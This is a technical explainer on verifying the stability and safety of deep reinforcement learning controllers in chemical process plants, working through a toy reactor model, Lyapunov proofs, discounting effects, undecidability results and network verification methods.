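# Verifying the stability and safety of deep reinforcement learning controllers in industrial process control

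## What a learned process controller is and what it must not do

A deep reinforcement learning (DRL) controller is a neural network that has learned by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to control a physical process such as a chemical reactor or a distillation column. At regular intervals it receives the plant's measurements and returns control actions, such as a new valve position. Most such controllers have run only in simulation, but some work on real equipment, including a reinforcement learning controller on a distillation column at the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. Verifying a DRL controller means showing that the process will settle where it should and avoid dangerous conditions on the way. Engineers have long had mathematical tools that do this for simple feedback loops, but those tools need a control law simple enough to analyse and a plant model they trust, and engineers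 often have neither for a trained network.

### The layers of a controlled plant

Running a process plant means holding temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels near chosen values, called setpoints, while feeds vary and equipment ages. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a test case since 1993. The plant's state has 50 variables, but the controllers receive only 41 noisy measurements. They can adjust eleven valves and the speed of an agitator.

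Most of the moment-to-moment work falls to PID controllers, which dominate this lowest layer, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues note in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). A PID controller computes its action $u$ from the error $e$, the gap between setpoint and measurement:

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

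The proportional term responds to the present error and the derivative term to how fast it is changing. The integral term grows as long as any error persists, and so removes small lasting offsets. An engineer tunes the three gains $K$. The theory behind this assumes linear dynamics, and a limit such as a maximum reactor temperature enters only indirectly, through the tuning, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out.

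At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a plant model to find the best sequence of future actions that respects explicit constraints, applies the first action, then measures again and repeats the calculation. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) places MPC below an economic optimisation that picks operating points every few hours or days, and above the PID loops that carry out the decisions within seconds.

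The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, calls the equipment for this everyday work the basic process control system. Its computers often form a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers across the site that operators supervise from a control room. HSE observes that designers normally build the basic process control system for flexibility and production rather than to prevent accidents, although accidents often result from its failure.

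Plants add layers of protection on top of the control system. When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm alerts an operator. If the excursion continues, a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and valves, forces the plant into a safe state. In Alhazmi's version of Tennessee Eastman, the plant shuts down when reactor pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa or reactor temperature exceeds 175 °C, and the alarm limits are set below those values to give operators time to react. Alhazmi calls the automatic shutdown an interlock. HSE calls it a trip and reserves "interlock" for a function that blocks a dangerous command before it takes effect.

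The learned controller still has to be reliable, even with an SIS behind it. Each failure of the everyday controller can place a demand on the protection behind it, so frequent failures use up safety margin even if each one ends in an orderly shutdown. An operator who has to respond to an alarm is usually assumed to fail one time in ten. HSE's guidance document *Control systems* lets a company claim no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, about eleven years, for a control system that it does not treat as safety-related. A company that wants to rely on its network failing less often than that must treat the network as safety equipment, which carries a far heavier burden of proof.

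### A reactor in one line

A real plant has too many variables to follow by hand. The essentials show up in a single equation for a reactor whose reaction gives off heat:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2\,x + u + w$$

Here $x$ is the deviation of the reactor temperature from its operating point, in a convenient unit. The cooling adjustment $u$ lies between −1 (the strongest extra cooling) and 1 (the largest cut in cooling). A disturbance $w$, such as a warmer feed, is zero unless stated otherwise. The factor 1.2 represents a problem with such reactors, where a hotter mixture reacts faster and heats itself further.

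Suppose the temperature must never deviate by more than 2. Without control, a deviation of 1 grows to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and then 2.07, which exceeds the limit after four steps. A schedule of cooling moves worked out in advance would not help for long, because an error of 0.01 in the starting temperature also grows by a factor of 1.2 each step and exceeds 2 after thirty steps. Nobody can stabilise an unstable plant without feedback, according to a textbook chapter from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

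Feedback makes the task easy. The rule $u = -0.7x$, clipped at the cooling limits, gives $x_{\text{next}} = 0.5x$ for small deviations, so each step halves the deviation. The controller and plant together form the closed loop. Stability is a property of this loop, so it can't be determined from the controller or the plant alone.

### How the controller learns

Reinforcement learning replaces the engineer's rule with one that an algorithm finds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues, 2020) calls the controller the agent and the plant its environment. At each step the agent observes the state (here $x$), applies an action (here $u$) and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The designer chooses the reward, which for the reactor could be minus the square of the new deviation. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions,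 and in a DRL controller a neural network computes it.

Training aims at the total of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third of its face value. (Bloor and colleagues minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.)

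The total future reward from an action isn't known when the action is taken, so most current methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate it for a given state and action. With the reactor at $x = 1$, the action $u = -0.7$ reduces the deviation to 0.5 and gives a reward of −0.25. Suppose the critic's earlier estimate for this action was −0.5, and its estimate for everything after the new state is −0.1. This step then gives a new estimate of −0.25 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.34, and the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. If the controller keeps halving the deviation, the true value is −0.32. The algorithm then adjusts the policy network slightly towards actions that the critic scores more highly, adds some randomness to try new actions, and repeats.

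It repeats this many times. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews one study that ran 10,000 training episodes, each a complete run of the process. No plant manager would allow that on a working reactor, so training normally starts on a simulator, and the finished network may then get a shorter round of adjustment on the real plant.

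Engineers might choose a learned controller over PID or MPC to reduce upkeep and computing time. MPC needs an accurate model, so when the plant drifts, engineers have to identify the model again, which can take two weeks or more and disturbs production, according to Spielberg and colleagues. Nonlinear MPC must also solve an optimisation problem at every step, whereas a trained network needs only a quick calculation. Devarakonda and colleagues cite a bioprocess controller that took three hours to train and 0.002 seconds to run. Engineers also hope for better control where the process is strongly nonlinear, has many interacting inputs or behaves randomly.

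That hope has mixed support. The same review reports a comparison on three simulated processes in which MPC with a model learned from data gave steadier results and needed less data, while reinforcement learning handled complicated dynamics better, such as those of a periodic separation process. Some engineers compromise. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) uses a DRL agent to find good operating parameters on a simulated industrial benchmark, then passes them to an ordinary PID controller to keep the PID controller's reliability. Bloor and colleagues list deployments on real equipment beyond ENEOS Materials, including acidity control in open algae ponds and temperature control in an industrial distillation column.

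### Stability, and what it leaves out

The training procedure above includes no stability condition. The reward favours small deviations, and a high score in simulation suggests that the loop settles, but stability needs its own definition. An operating point is asymptotically stable if small deviations stay small and eventually die out. More exactly, for any tolerance there is a range of starting deviations around zero from which the loop never exceeds that tolerance, and any deviation that starts close enough to zero tends to zero. The reactor is asymptotically stable under $u = -0.7x$ but not under the weaker rule $u = -0.2x$, which gives $x_{\text{next}} = x$, so a deviation stays the same size.

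The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop returns to the operating point. In the example reactor, no controller, learned or otherwise, can make this region include every state. At $x = 5$ the heating term gives 6 and full cooling subtracts 1, so the temperature stays at 5. Above 5 it runs away whatever the controller does. Limits on valves and pumps create such points of no return in real plants too. An engineer therefore wants a proof of stability near the operating point and a region that is guaranteed to lie inside the true region of attraction. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) formulates the verification problem this way.

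A controller that eventually returns the reactor to its target is still unsafe if the reactor can explode on the way. A trained network might behave like $u = -0.7x$ everywhere except between 1.7 and 2, where it outputs zero. This defect is easy to miss if training runs seldom visited that range. If the reactor starts at 1.8, it goes to 2.16, which is over the limit, then to 1.59, 0.91 and 0.46, and continues towards zero. The loop is asymptotically stable and 1.8 belongs to its region of attraction, but the controller is unsafe. In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, Serry, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore use a narrower set, the safe domain of attraction, which contains only the starting states from which the loop converges without ever leaving the permitted states. For the defective network, that set stops at 1.7.

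An invariant set, which is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside, captures safety but not convergence. Under the sound rule $u = -0.7x$, the range from −2 to 2 is invariant: from 2, full cooling leads to 1.4. The temperature stays within the limit even with a disturbance $w$ of up to 0.6 in either direction, but a lasting disturbance prevents it from returning to zero. With $w$ fixed at 0.3, this loop settles at 0.6. No network that receives only the current temperature can avoid such an offset, because at $x = 0$ it would have to output −0.3 when the disturbance is present and 0 when it is absent, and its input is the same in both cases. A PID controller's integral term removes the offset by accumulating past error. Bloor and colleagues list offset-free tracking and guaranteed stability among the things that standard reinforcement learning does not provide by itself.

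### Always, or on average

A safety constraint is a condition that the plant must meet while it runs, such as $|x| \le 2$. Constraints on the action are simple to enforce because the software can clip the network's output to the valve's range. Constraints on the state are much harder to enforce because the state also depends on how the plant responds.

The word "satisfy" also hides a choice. A hard constraint holds at every single step. Much of the reinforcement learning literature on safety uses something weaker, the constrained Markov decision process, which attaches a cost $c$ to undesirable events and bounds its expected discounted total:

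$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le \kappa$$

Let $c$ be 1 for each step that the reactor spends above its limit, and 0 otherwise. A policy that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and overheats for five steps in the hundredth has an average cost of at most 0.05 per run. If the designer set $\kappa$ at 0.1, that policy meets the constraint. Discounting makes the problem worse because, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a breach fifty steps into the run counts about one two-hundredth as much as a breach at the start, even though it is just as dangerous to the vessel.

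A chance constraint falls between the two, requiring the state to stay within limits with at least a stated probability at each step. Alhazmi's control loops act every 36 seconds, or 2,400 times a day, so even a 99.9% probability per step allows an average of 2.4 violations a day.

Statistical constraints are sometimes the right choice. A hard constraint makes sense only with a bound on the disturbance $w$. If $w$ can take any value, however rarely, no controller can guarantee that the example reactor stays below 2, so any guarantee has to be stated as a probability. For many product-quality targets, a constraint on the average is enough, but a result about averages does not show that a controller will respect a pressure limit.

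When a constraint must hold matters as much as how strict it is. Safety in operation concerns the finished policy, while safety during training concerns every action the algorithm tries as it learns. At $x = 1.8$, one exploratory action of $u = 1$ sends the reactor to 3.16. In a simulator, this is harmless and gives the critic useful data. Bloor and colleagues judge that process plants typically need hard constraints in both phases, whereas the standard methods mainly provide statistical ones for the finished policy.

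Training in a simulator does not always keep the two phases separate, either. The algae-pond controller learned offline from the records of a PID controller, and its developers then adjusted it every day on the real ponds. An engineer verifying the network would have had to repeat the verification after each adjustment.

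## Why classical stability proofs do not carry over

Stability proofs for simple loops are short. Working through one for the example reactor shows what the proof requires, and most of those requirements are hard to meet when a trained network controls a real plant.

### One proof in full

Take the reactor without limits on its cooling, $x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u$, and the rule $u = -0.5x$. Substituting the rule into the plant equation gives

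$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x - 0.5x = 0.7x$$

Now let $V(x) = x^2$, which measures how far the reactor is from its operating point. After one step,

$$V(x_{\text{next}}) = (0.7x)^2 = 0.49\,V(x)$$

$V$ is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else, and falls by 51% at every step. The deviation therefore never exceeds its starting size and tends to zero, so the operating point is asymptotically stable. This holds for any starting state, so the region of attraction contains every state.

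A function like $V$ is called a Lyapunov function. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, state the general theorem for a loop $x_{\text{next}} = f(x, \pi(x))$, where $\pi$ is the policy. The operating point is asymptotically stable if some continuous $V$ is zero there, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

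$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) - V(x) < 0$$

at every other state. Nobody has to compute a trajectory, because the condition concerns a single step. The price is that it must hold at every state, and there are infinitely many of them.

The proof still mostly works with the cooling limits restored. Above $x = 2$ the plant gets full cooling, and $V$ still falls as long as $x$ is below 5, beyond which full cooling cannot bring the plant back. The same argument applies on the cold side, so the proof holds for every starting value of $x$ between −5 and 5.

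The proof used a control law simple enough to substitute into the plant equation, and it used the plant equation itself, including the number 1.2. It also assumed that the controller acts without delay on the true value of $x$, and that $x$ is the whole state. Researchers have proved stability for several versions of MPC, on linear and nonlinear plants, even though its control law is far more complicated than $u = -0.5x$. Spielberg and colleagues point out that their DRL controller has no comparable proof. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Lin, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) cites the missing guarantees as one reason practitioners hesitate to use DRL.

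### The network has a formula

A common explanation is that proofs fail because a neural network has no formula. This is wrong. Once training stops, the network is a fixed formula, usually made of very simple parts. A popular one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units reproduce the reactor's clipped rule exactly:

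$$u = \max(0,\;1 - 0.5x) - \max(0,\;-1 - 0.5x) - 1$$

At $x = 1$ this gives 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5, and at $x = 4$ it gives −1, which is full cooling.

Each unit is either on or off, and each on/off pattern reduces the formula to a straight line. Only three of the four patterns occur, and they give $u = 1$ for $x$ below −2, $u = -0.5x$ between −2 and 2, and $u = -1$ above 2. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) describes a ReLU policy of any size this way, as a list of regions with one linear rule $u = W_r x + b_r$ in each.

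They compare such policies to gain scheduling, the standard practice of giving a controller different gains for different operating ranges. An engineer picks a few meaningful ranges, such as low and high throughput, and can analyse them one at a time. The network lacks such ranges, because its regions come from training and nobody chose their number or borders.

How many regions there are depends heavily on the number of inputs. A network with two layers of 64 ReLU units has 128 units and so at most $2^{128}$ on–off patterns, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Far fewer occur in practice. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, estimate the typical number as

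$$\frac{(\text{units})^{\text{inputs}}}{\text{inputs}!}$$

when there are many more units than inputs. For 128 units and two inputs, that is 8,192. Their experiments with image classifiers, on two-dimensional slices of the input space, started near this estimate and changed little during training. Cohan and colleagues found much the same in policies trained on simulated walking and swimming tasks. Along a fixed trajectory, the number of region changes rose by only about half during training.

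A small network with two or three inputs divides its input space into few enough regions that a computer can analyze each one. Analyzing each region is not feasible when the inputs are the 41 measurements of the Tennessee Eastman process, because even a single layer of 128 units can divide the input space into about $10^{34}$ regions. Network verifiers can handle much larger problems because they rule out many regions at once.

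### The plant often does not

In process control, the plant is more often the part that lacks a formula. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, notes that many closed-loop methods need plant dynamics in a form that the verification tool can handle. A simulator good enough for training may not meet that condition, because it can return the next state without exposing any equations. Size is also a problem. A single distillation column can have hundreds of state variables, according to Bloor and colleagues.

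Bloor and colleagues also distinguish a sound model with uncertain numbers from a model with the wrong structure. Stability proofs still work quite well when the numbers are uncertain. If the reactor's heating factor is some unknown $a$ instead of 1.2, the rule $u = -0.5x$ gives $x_{\text{next}} = (a - 0.5)x$, and $V$ still falls at every step for any $a$ between −0.5 and 1.5. The engineer only needs good reason to believe that $a$ stays below 1.5.

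A wrong structure is worse. Suppose the reaction heat grows faster than the linear model allows, so that the real loop is

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.7x + 0.1x^3$$

At a deviation of 0.3, the extra term adds less than 0.003, which would be too small to distinguish from measurement noise. But with this term, $V$ falls only while $0.7 + 0.1x^2$ is below 1, that is, for deviations smaller than about 1.73. Starting from 1.8, the deviation grows to 1.84, 1.92 and then 2.05, which is over the reactor's limit of 2. The algebra in the linear proof was correct, but its guarantee of recovery from every state does not hold once the extra term is included.

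Plants also change. If deposits on the cooling surface reduce the effect of each cooling move to a fraction $b$ of its original value, the loop becomes $x_{\text{next}} = (1.2 - 0.5b)x$. It stops converging when $b$ falls to 0.4. The original proof is still correct for $b = 1$, but it does not cover the changed plant.

Batch processes, which make a product in separate runs, have no fixed operating point. Lin and colleagues model them with equations whose coefficients change during the run, and the usual laboratory measure of product quality is available only after the run ends. Asymptotic stability describes behavior as time goes to infinity, so for a batch it is more useful to ask whether the process stays close to its planned course until the run ends.

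### Delays, hidden states and continued learning

Dead time is the delay between a control action and its first effect, for example while fluid travels down a pipe. Suppose each cooling move reaches the reactor three steps late:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - 0.5\,x_{t-3}$$

Under the control rule that passed the proof, the temperature starts at a deviation of 1 with no earlier moves under way, rises to 1.73, swings to −2.78 and keeps oscillating more and more widely.

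With a delay of only one step the loop is stable, but the proof still fails because $x^2$ rises when the first step takes the deviation from 1 to 1.2. The next temperature now also depends on the cooling move already on its way, so the current temperature is no longer the whole state. A valid Lyapunov function has to include that move, and every further step of delay adds another variable. Designers of learned controllers face the same problem. Bloor and colleagues describe a polymerisation reactor controller whose developers added past data to its inputs to deal with delays.

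Other parts of the state never reach the controller. Tennessee Eastman has more state variables than measurements, and Spielberg and colleagues list full observation of the state among the assumptions behind their controller that need more work. An estimator such as a Kalman filter can infer the missing values from a model and past measurements, and Lin and colleagues use one to supply their learning agent with states. The estimator has its own dynamics and errors, so a proof has to cover the plant, the network and the estimator together.

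If the network keeps learning on the plant, a stability proof for its current weights does not cover later ones. Proving every version stable would not be enough either, because switching between stable versions can make the plant unstable. For example, in a plant with two state variables, one version of the controller might turn the state $(x, y)$ into $(2y, 0)$ and another might turn it into $(0, 2x)$. Either version alone brings any state to zero within two steps. If the software alternates between them, the state $(0, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$, then $(0, 4)$, then $(8, 0)$, and keeps growing without limit. A proof for a controller that keeps learning must therefore cover the updates as well, for instance with a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every version.

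### The best possible score with an unstable loop

Even without these obstacles, the loop can be unstable, because maximizing a discounted reward does not guarantee stability. This holds when the plant is linear and known exactly, the controller measures its full state, and training finds the optimal policy.

Let each step on the reactor cost $x^2 + 10u^2$, so that moving the cooling is expensive, and leave out the limits on $u$. The best policy minimises

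$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\left(x_k^2 + 10u_k^2\right)$$

For a linear plant with a quadratic cost like this one, the lowest achievable total from state $x$ has the form $Px^2$ for some number $P$. It must equal the cost of the present step plus the discounted total from the next state, with the best choice of $u$:

$$Px^2 = \min_u\left[x^2 + 10u^2 + \gamma P(1.2x + u)^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives a linear rule $u = -kx$, and substituting it back gives an equation for $P$:

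$$k = \frac{1.2\,\gamma P}{10 + \gamma P}, \qquad P = 1 + \frac{14.4\,\gamma P}{10 + \gamma P}$$

The equation for $P$ is the discounted Riccati equation, which *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives for any number of variables.

With $\gamma = 0.5$ the equation becomes $P^2 + 4.6P - 20 = 0$, so $P \approx 2.73$ and $k \approx 0.144$. The loop is then $x_{\text{next}} \approx 1.056x$. A deviation of 1 grows by 5.6% a step and passes 2 after thirteen steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the equation becomes $0.99P^2 - 5.246P - 10 = 0$, so $P \approx 6.79$ and $k \approx 0.48$. The loop is then $x_{\text{next}} \approx 0.72x$, which is stable. The loop becomes stable once $\gamma$ rises above about 0.59.

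The training worked as intended, because at $\gamma = 0.5$ the unstable policy has the lowest total discounted cost, 2.73 from a starting deviation of 1. The total is 3.57 if the cooling is left unchanged and 4.64 under the provably stable rule $u = -0.5x$. By the time the deviation passes 2, discounting has reduced each step's cost to about one eight-thousandth of its undiscounted value. A learning curve would therefore show steady improvement even though the resulting controller lets the reactor run away.

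*Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) explains the effect. A discounted problem of this type is equivalent to an undiscounted one on a damped plant, with every coefficient multiplied by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the reactor's factor of 1.2 shrinks to 0.85, so the algorithm is in effect designing a controller for a reactor that cools down by itself and needs very little control.

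The same calculation shows why an engineer can't simply use the critic, which estimates future reward, as a Lyapunov function. Even a perfect critic, whose value here is $-Px^2$, gives $V = Px^2$, which falls from one step to the next only if the cost of the current step exceeds $(1-\gamma)V(x)$. At $x = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the cost is 1.21 and the threshold is 1.36, so $V$ rises. At $x = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost is 3.33 and the threshold is 0.07, so $V$ falls and proves stability.

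Long and colleagues repeat a published example, $x_{\text{next}} = 2x + u$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$, in which the optimal loop is stable only for discount factors above 1/3. De Brusse and colleagues present a plant with two state variables whose optimal loop is unstable for discount factors from 0.02 to 0.12 and stable on either side of that range, so raising the discount factor can destabilise a stable loop.

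Designers usually choose a discount factor near 1, and de Brusse and colleagues cite a proof that the optimal loop in linear problems of this kind is always stable once the factor is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the plant and the control interval. If the controller acts ten times as often, a factor of 0.933 per step discounts the future as fast in real time as 0.5 did before. The proof also applies only to the exact optimum of a linear problem, while a trained network approximates the optimum, usually on a nonlinear plant, and its score doesn't show how the errors are distributed over the states.

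### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Even with exact formulas for both the network and the plant, an engineer may be unable to determine whether the loop, starting from a given set of states, can ever enter a forbidden set. This reachability problem is undecidable for general hybrid systems, which combine continuous quantities such as temperature with discrete switches such as a pump turning on. Undecidable means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case.

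Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, show that reachability is undecidable even with a trivial plant, a single starting state and a ReLU network with six hidden layers. Their proof uses simple programs with two counters, whose instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops. The network takes the current line number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction. The plant copies these outputs back to the inputs, so running the loop runs the program. If the forbidden set consists of all states at the stop line, the loop reaches it exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that solved every reachability problem would therefore also solve the halting problem for these programs,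 which is impossible.

Verifying stability has the same difficulty. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every linear plant with a ReLU controller, whether the loop is asymptotically stable from all starting states. The proof combines an earlier result about linear systems with clipping and the fact that two ReLU units can clip a signal, as they did for the reactor.

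These theorems rule out a single method that works for every loop, but many individual loops are still easy to decide. For the reactor under $u = -0.5x$, for example, a one-step calculation shows that the range from −2 to 2 is invariant. Korda gives a method that searches for a Lyapunov function and demonstrates it on examples with up to 50 state variables and networks of up to 30 layers. If the search fails, the loop could be either stable or unstable, and there is no computable limit on how large a search would have been enough.

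The counter program also needs unlimited time and counters that can grow without bound. Over a fixed number of steps, and with a plant made of linear pieces, an algorithm can compute the reachable states exactly. For nonlinear plants, this is not always possible even over a limited time, whatever the controller, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). The remedy is to compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may include others. If this set avoids the forbidden states, the loop is safe; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, stress that a failed certification does not mean a controller is unsafe.

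### What a finite number of tests leaves open

Testing needs no formula for the network or the plant, but without further information, a finite set of tests cannot show how the loop behaves between the tested states. For example, a network that outputs $u = -0.5x$ except for a spike between $x = 1.501$ and $x = 1.502$ passes every test at a multiple of 0.1.

A bound on how fast the network's output can change, called a Lipschitz constant, extends test results to the states between the tested ones. Suppose an engineer tests one step of the reactor at 41 evenly spaced states from −2 to 2, and the next deviation is never larger than 1.4. Suppose also that the network's output can change by at most 10 for each unit of change in $x$. The next state then changes by at most 1.2 + 10 = 11.2 per unit. Every state is within 0.05 of a tested one, so no next deviation can exceed 1.4 + 11.2 × 0.05 = 1.96.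 Together, the 41 tests and the bound prove that the reactor stays within its limit forever. With a bound of 12 instead of 10, the same calculation gives 2.06 and the proof fails, even though the test results are the same.

For a ReLU network, an engineer can calculate such a bound from the weights, but simple methods often give one far above the true value. The plant also needs a bound, which is hard to obtain without a model. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Testing 41 values for each of the 50 state variables in Tennessee Eastman, in every combination, would take more than $10^{80}$ tests.

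Even in one dimension, this grid proves only that the reactor stays within the limit. To prove that it also settles, the engineer must show that $V$ falls at states arbitrarily close to zero, but the fall shrinks towards zero there, so any fixed gap between tests is too wide. The engineer therefore has to analyse the loop near the operating point separately, for example from the network's linear rule there.

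### What "formal methods do not apply" can mean

Engineers sometimes say that formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how a system behaves, do not apply to DRL controllers. They may mean that verification is impossible in principle, that it takes too many resources, or that no adequate model exists to verify against.

The undecidability theorems support the claim that general verification is impossible in principle, which is why every general tool must sometimes answer "unknown" or fail to finish. This claim is the least useful one for judging a particular controller because it gives no reason to expect such a result for a given reactor and network. An engineer can often avoid the problem by fixing a time limit or accepting a cautious estimate of the reachable states.

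Even when a verification algorithm exists, it may take too long to run. Checking whether a single pass through a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Closed loops are harder to verify because the network acts again at every step. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, put the worst case at $2^{tn}$ for $t$ steps and $n$ units, compared with $2^n$ for one step. An hour of control at 36-second intervals is 100 steps, which gives $2^{12{,}800}$ for 128 units. Real cases are usually far below the worst case, and Fink and colleagues report that current tools have verified properties of networks with tens of thousands of ReLU units when the network is analysed alone. Using a smaller network, fewer inputs, a shorter time span or a rougher approximation reduces the computing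 time.

None of those measures helps when the model is missing. An engineer can verify the network against a simulator, but the result applies to the plant only if the engineer can bound the difference between the two. In the reactor with the extra cubic term, analyzing the linear model could not have revealed that recovery stops at a deviation of 1.73. Finding that limit requires knowledge of the reaction or measurements at larger deviations, which operators normally try to avoid.

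## Writing requirements as properties and checking the network alone

Without an adequate plant model, an engineer still has the network's weights, so verification can start with the network alone. Before any tool can run, people have to turn a hazard such as "the reactor may overheat" into a statement about numbers that is either true or false.

### From a hazard to a formula

Fink and colleagues give two example requirements for a heated process. The temperature should settle around 30 °C, which is a functional requirement because it describes what the controller is for. It must also never exceed 60 °C, which is a safety requirement.

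They describe a sequence, recommended by recent standards on machine learning, in which three specialists refine the safety requirement. A functional safety engineer sets the limit of 60 °C after analysing the risks. A control engineer makes it concrete by stating, for instance, which sensor counts, which starting temperatures are possible and how far the feed temperature may vary. A formal methods expert then writes the result as a formula that a verification tool accepts. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, the formula is

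$$\Box\,(T \le 60)$$

where □ means "at every time step". The functional requirement could become

$$\Diamond\Box\,(29 \le T \le 31)$$

where ◇ means "at some time step". The temperature must eventually enter the range and then stay there.

Writing the formula exposes decisions that nobody has made yet. "Around 30" leaves open whether 28.5 is acceptable. The formula also has no deadline, so a plant that takes a month to settle satisfies it. The control engineer then has to revise the requirement to fill such gaps, and Fink and colleagues expect several rounds before the specification is precise. They add that specialists often misunderstand each other because they use different vocabularies, and that each tool tends to accept only the kinds of requirement common in the field it came from. They would like a toolset that safety and control engineers can use directly, similar to NASA's requirements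 tool FRET.

### One decision or a whole trajectory

Both formulas are temporal properties: they describe how the temperature develops over time, so checking them requires some knowledge of the plant. A static property concerns a single pass through the network. It has the form

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x) \in Y$$

which means that for every input in the set $X$, the action lies in the set $Y$. For the example reactor, an engineer might require at least half of full cooling whenever the deviation is between 1 and 4. Then $X$ is the range from 1 to 4, and $Y$ is the range from −1 to −0.5.

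The requirement from the hazard analysis is that the reactor must not overheat, not that it must receive this much cooling. The engineer therefore has to argue separately that this much cooling helps to prevent overheating.

Some static properties compare two runs of the same network. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, write them as

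$$f\big(\pi(x),\,\pi(x+s)\big) \le d$$

for every input $x$ in a range and every allowed change $s$. For robustness, $s$ is a small change in any of the inputs, such as sensor noise, and $f$ is the size of the change in the action. For monotonicity, $s$ raises a single input and $f$ measures any movement of the action in the wrong direction. A monotonicity property for the reactor is that a higher temperature never leads to less cooling.

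The choice of $X$ largely determines how useful a proof is. Earlier checks of DRL controllers in computer networking each covered only the inputs close to one chosen input. Someone has to choose which inputs to check around, and the regions between them go unchecked. Zangooei and colleagues let $x$ range over most or all of the controller's operating range, which makes the problem computationally much harder.

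What an engineer can hope to establish depends on what they have to work with:

| What the engineer has | Kind of claim | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | For every input in a range, the action lies in a given set | Between 1 and 4, the network applies at least half of full cooling |
| The weights and a plant model with bounded error | Every trajectory from a given set stays within limits, or returns to the operating point | From any start between −2 and 2, the deviation never exceeds 2 |
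| A simulator they can run but not analyse | With a stated confidence, failures are rarer than a stated rate under the simulated conditions | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 run in 1,000 exceeds 2 |
| A trusted fallback controller and a rule for when it takes over | The plant stays within limits whatever the network does | If the fallback acts whenever the deviation exceeds 0.8, the deviation stays below 2 |

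### Intervals and straight lines

The simplest way to prove a static property is interval propagation, which sends a range of values through the network instead of a single number. The reactor's network is

$$u = \max(0,\;1 - 0.5x) - \max(0,\;-1 - 0.5x) - 1$$

For $x$ between 1 and 4, the input to the first unit lies between −1 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The input to the second unit is always negative, so its output is 0. The action therefore lies between −1 and −0.5. This proves the cooling requirement for every temperature in this range, using only a few additions.

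Intervals often give a much worse result. Take a small network that receives a control error $e$ between −1 and 1:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(e) + \text{ReLU}(-e)$$

The output is the size of the error, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose $u$ is required to be at most 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2 and the proof fails. That bound assumes both units can output 1 at once, which would require $e$ to be both 1 and −1.

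Splitting the input range at $e = 0$ removes the problem. For negative errors, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so $u$ is at most 1. For positive errors, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so $u$ is again at most 1. The two halves cover every error, so the requirement holds.

Linear bound propagation avoids the split by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. When a unit's input $z$ can be anywhere between a negative value $l$ and a positive value $h$, the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

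$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{h\,(z-l)}{h-l}$$

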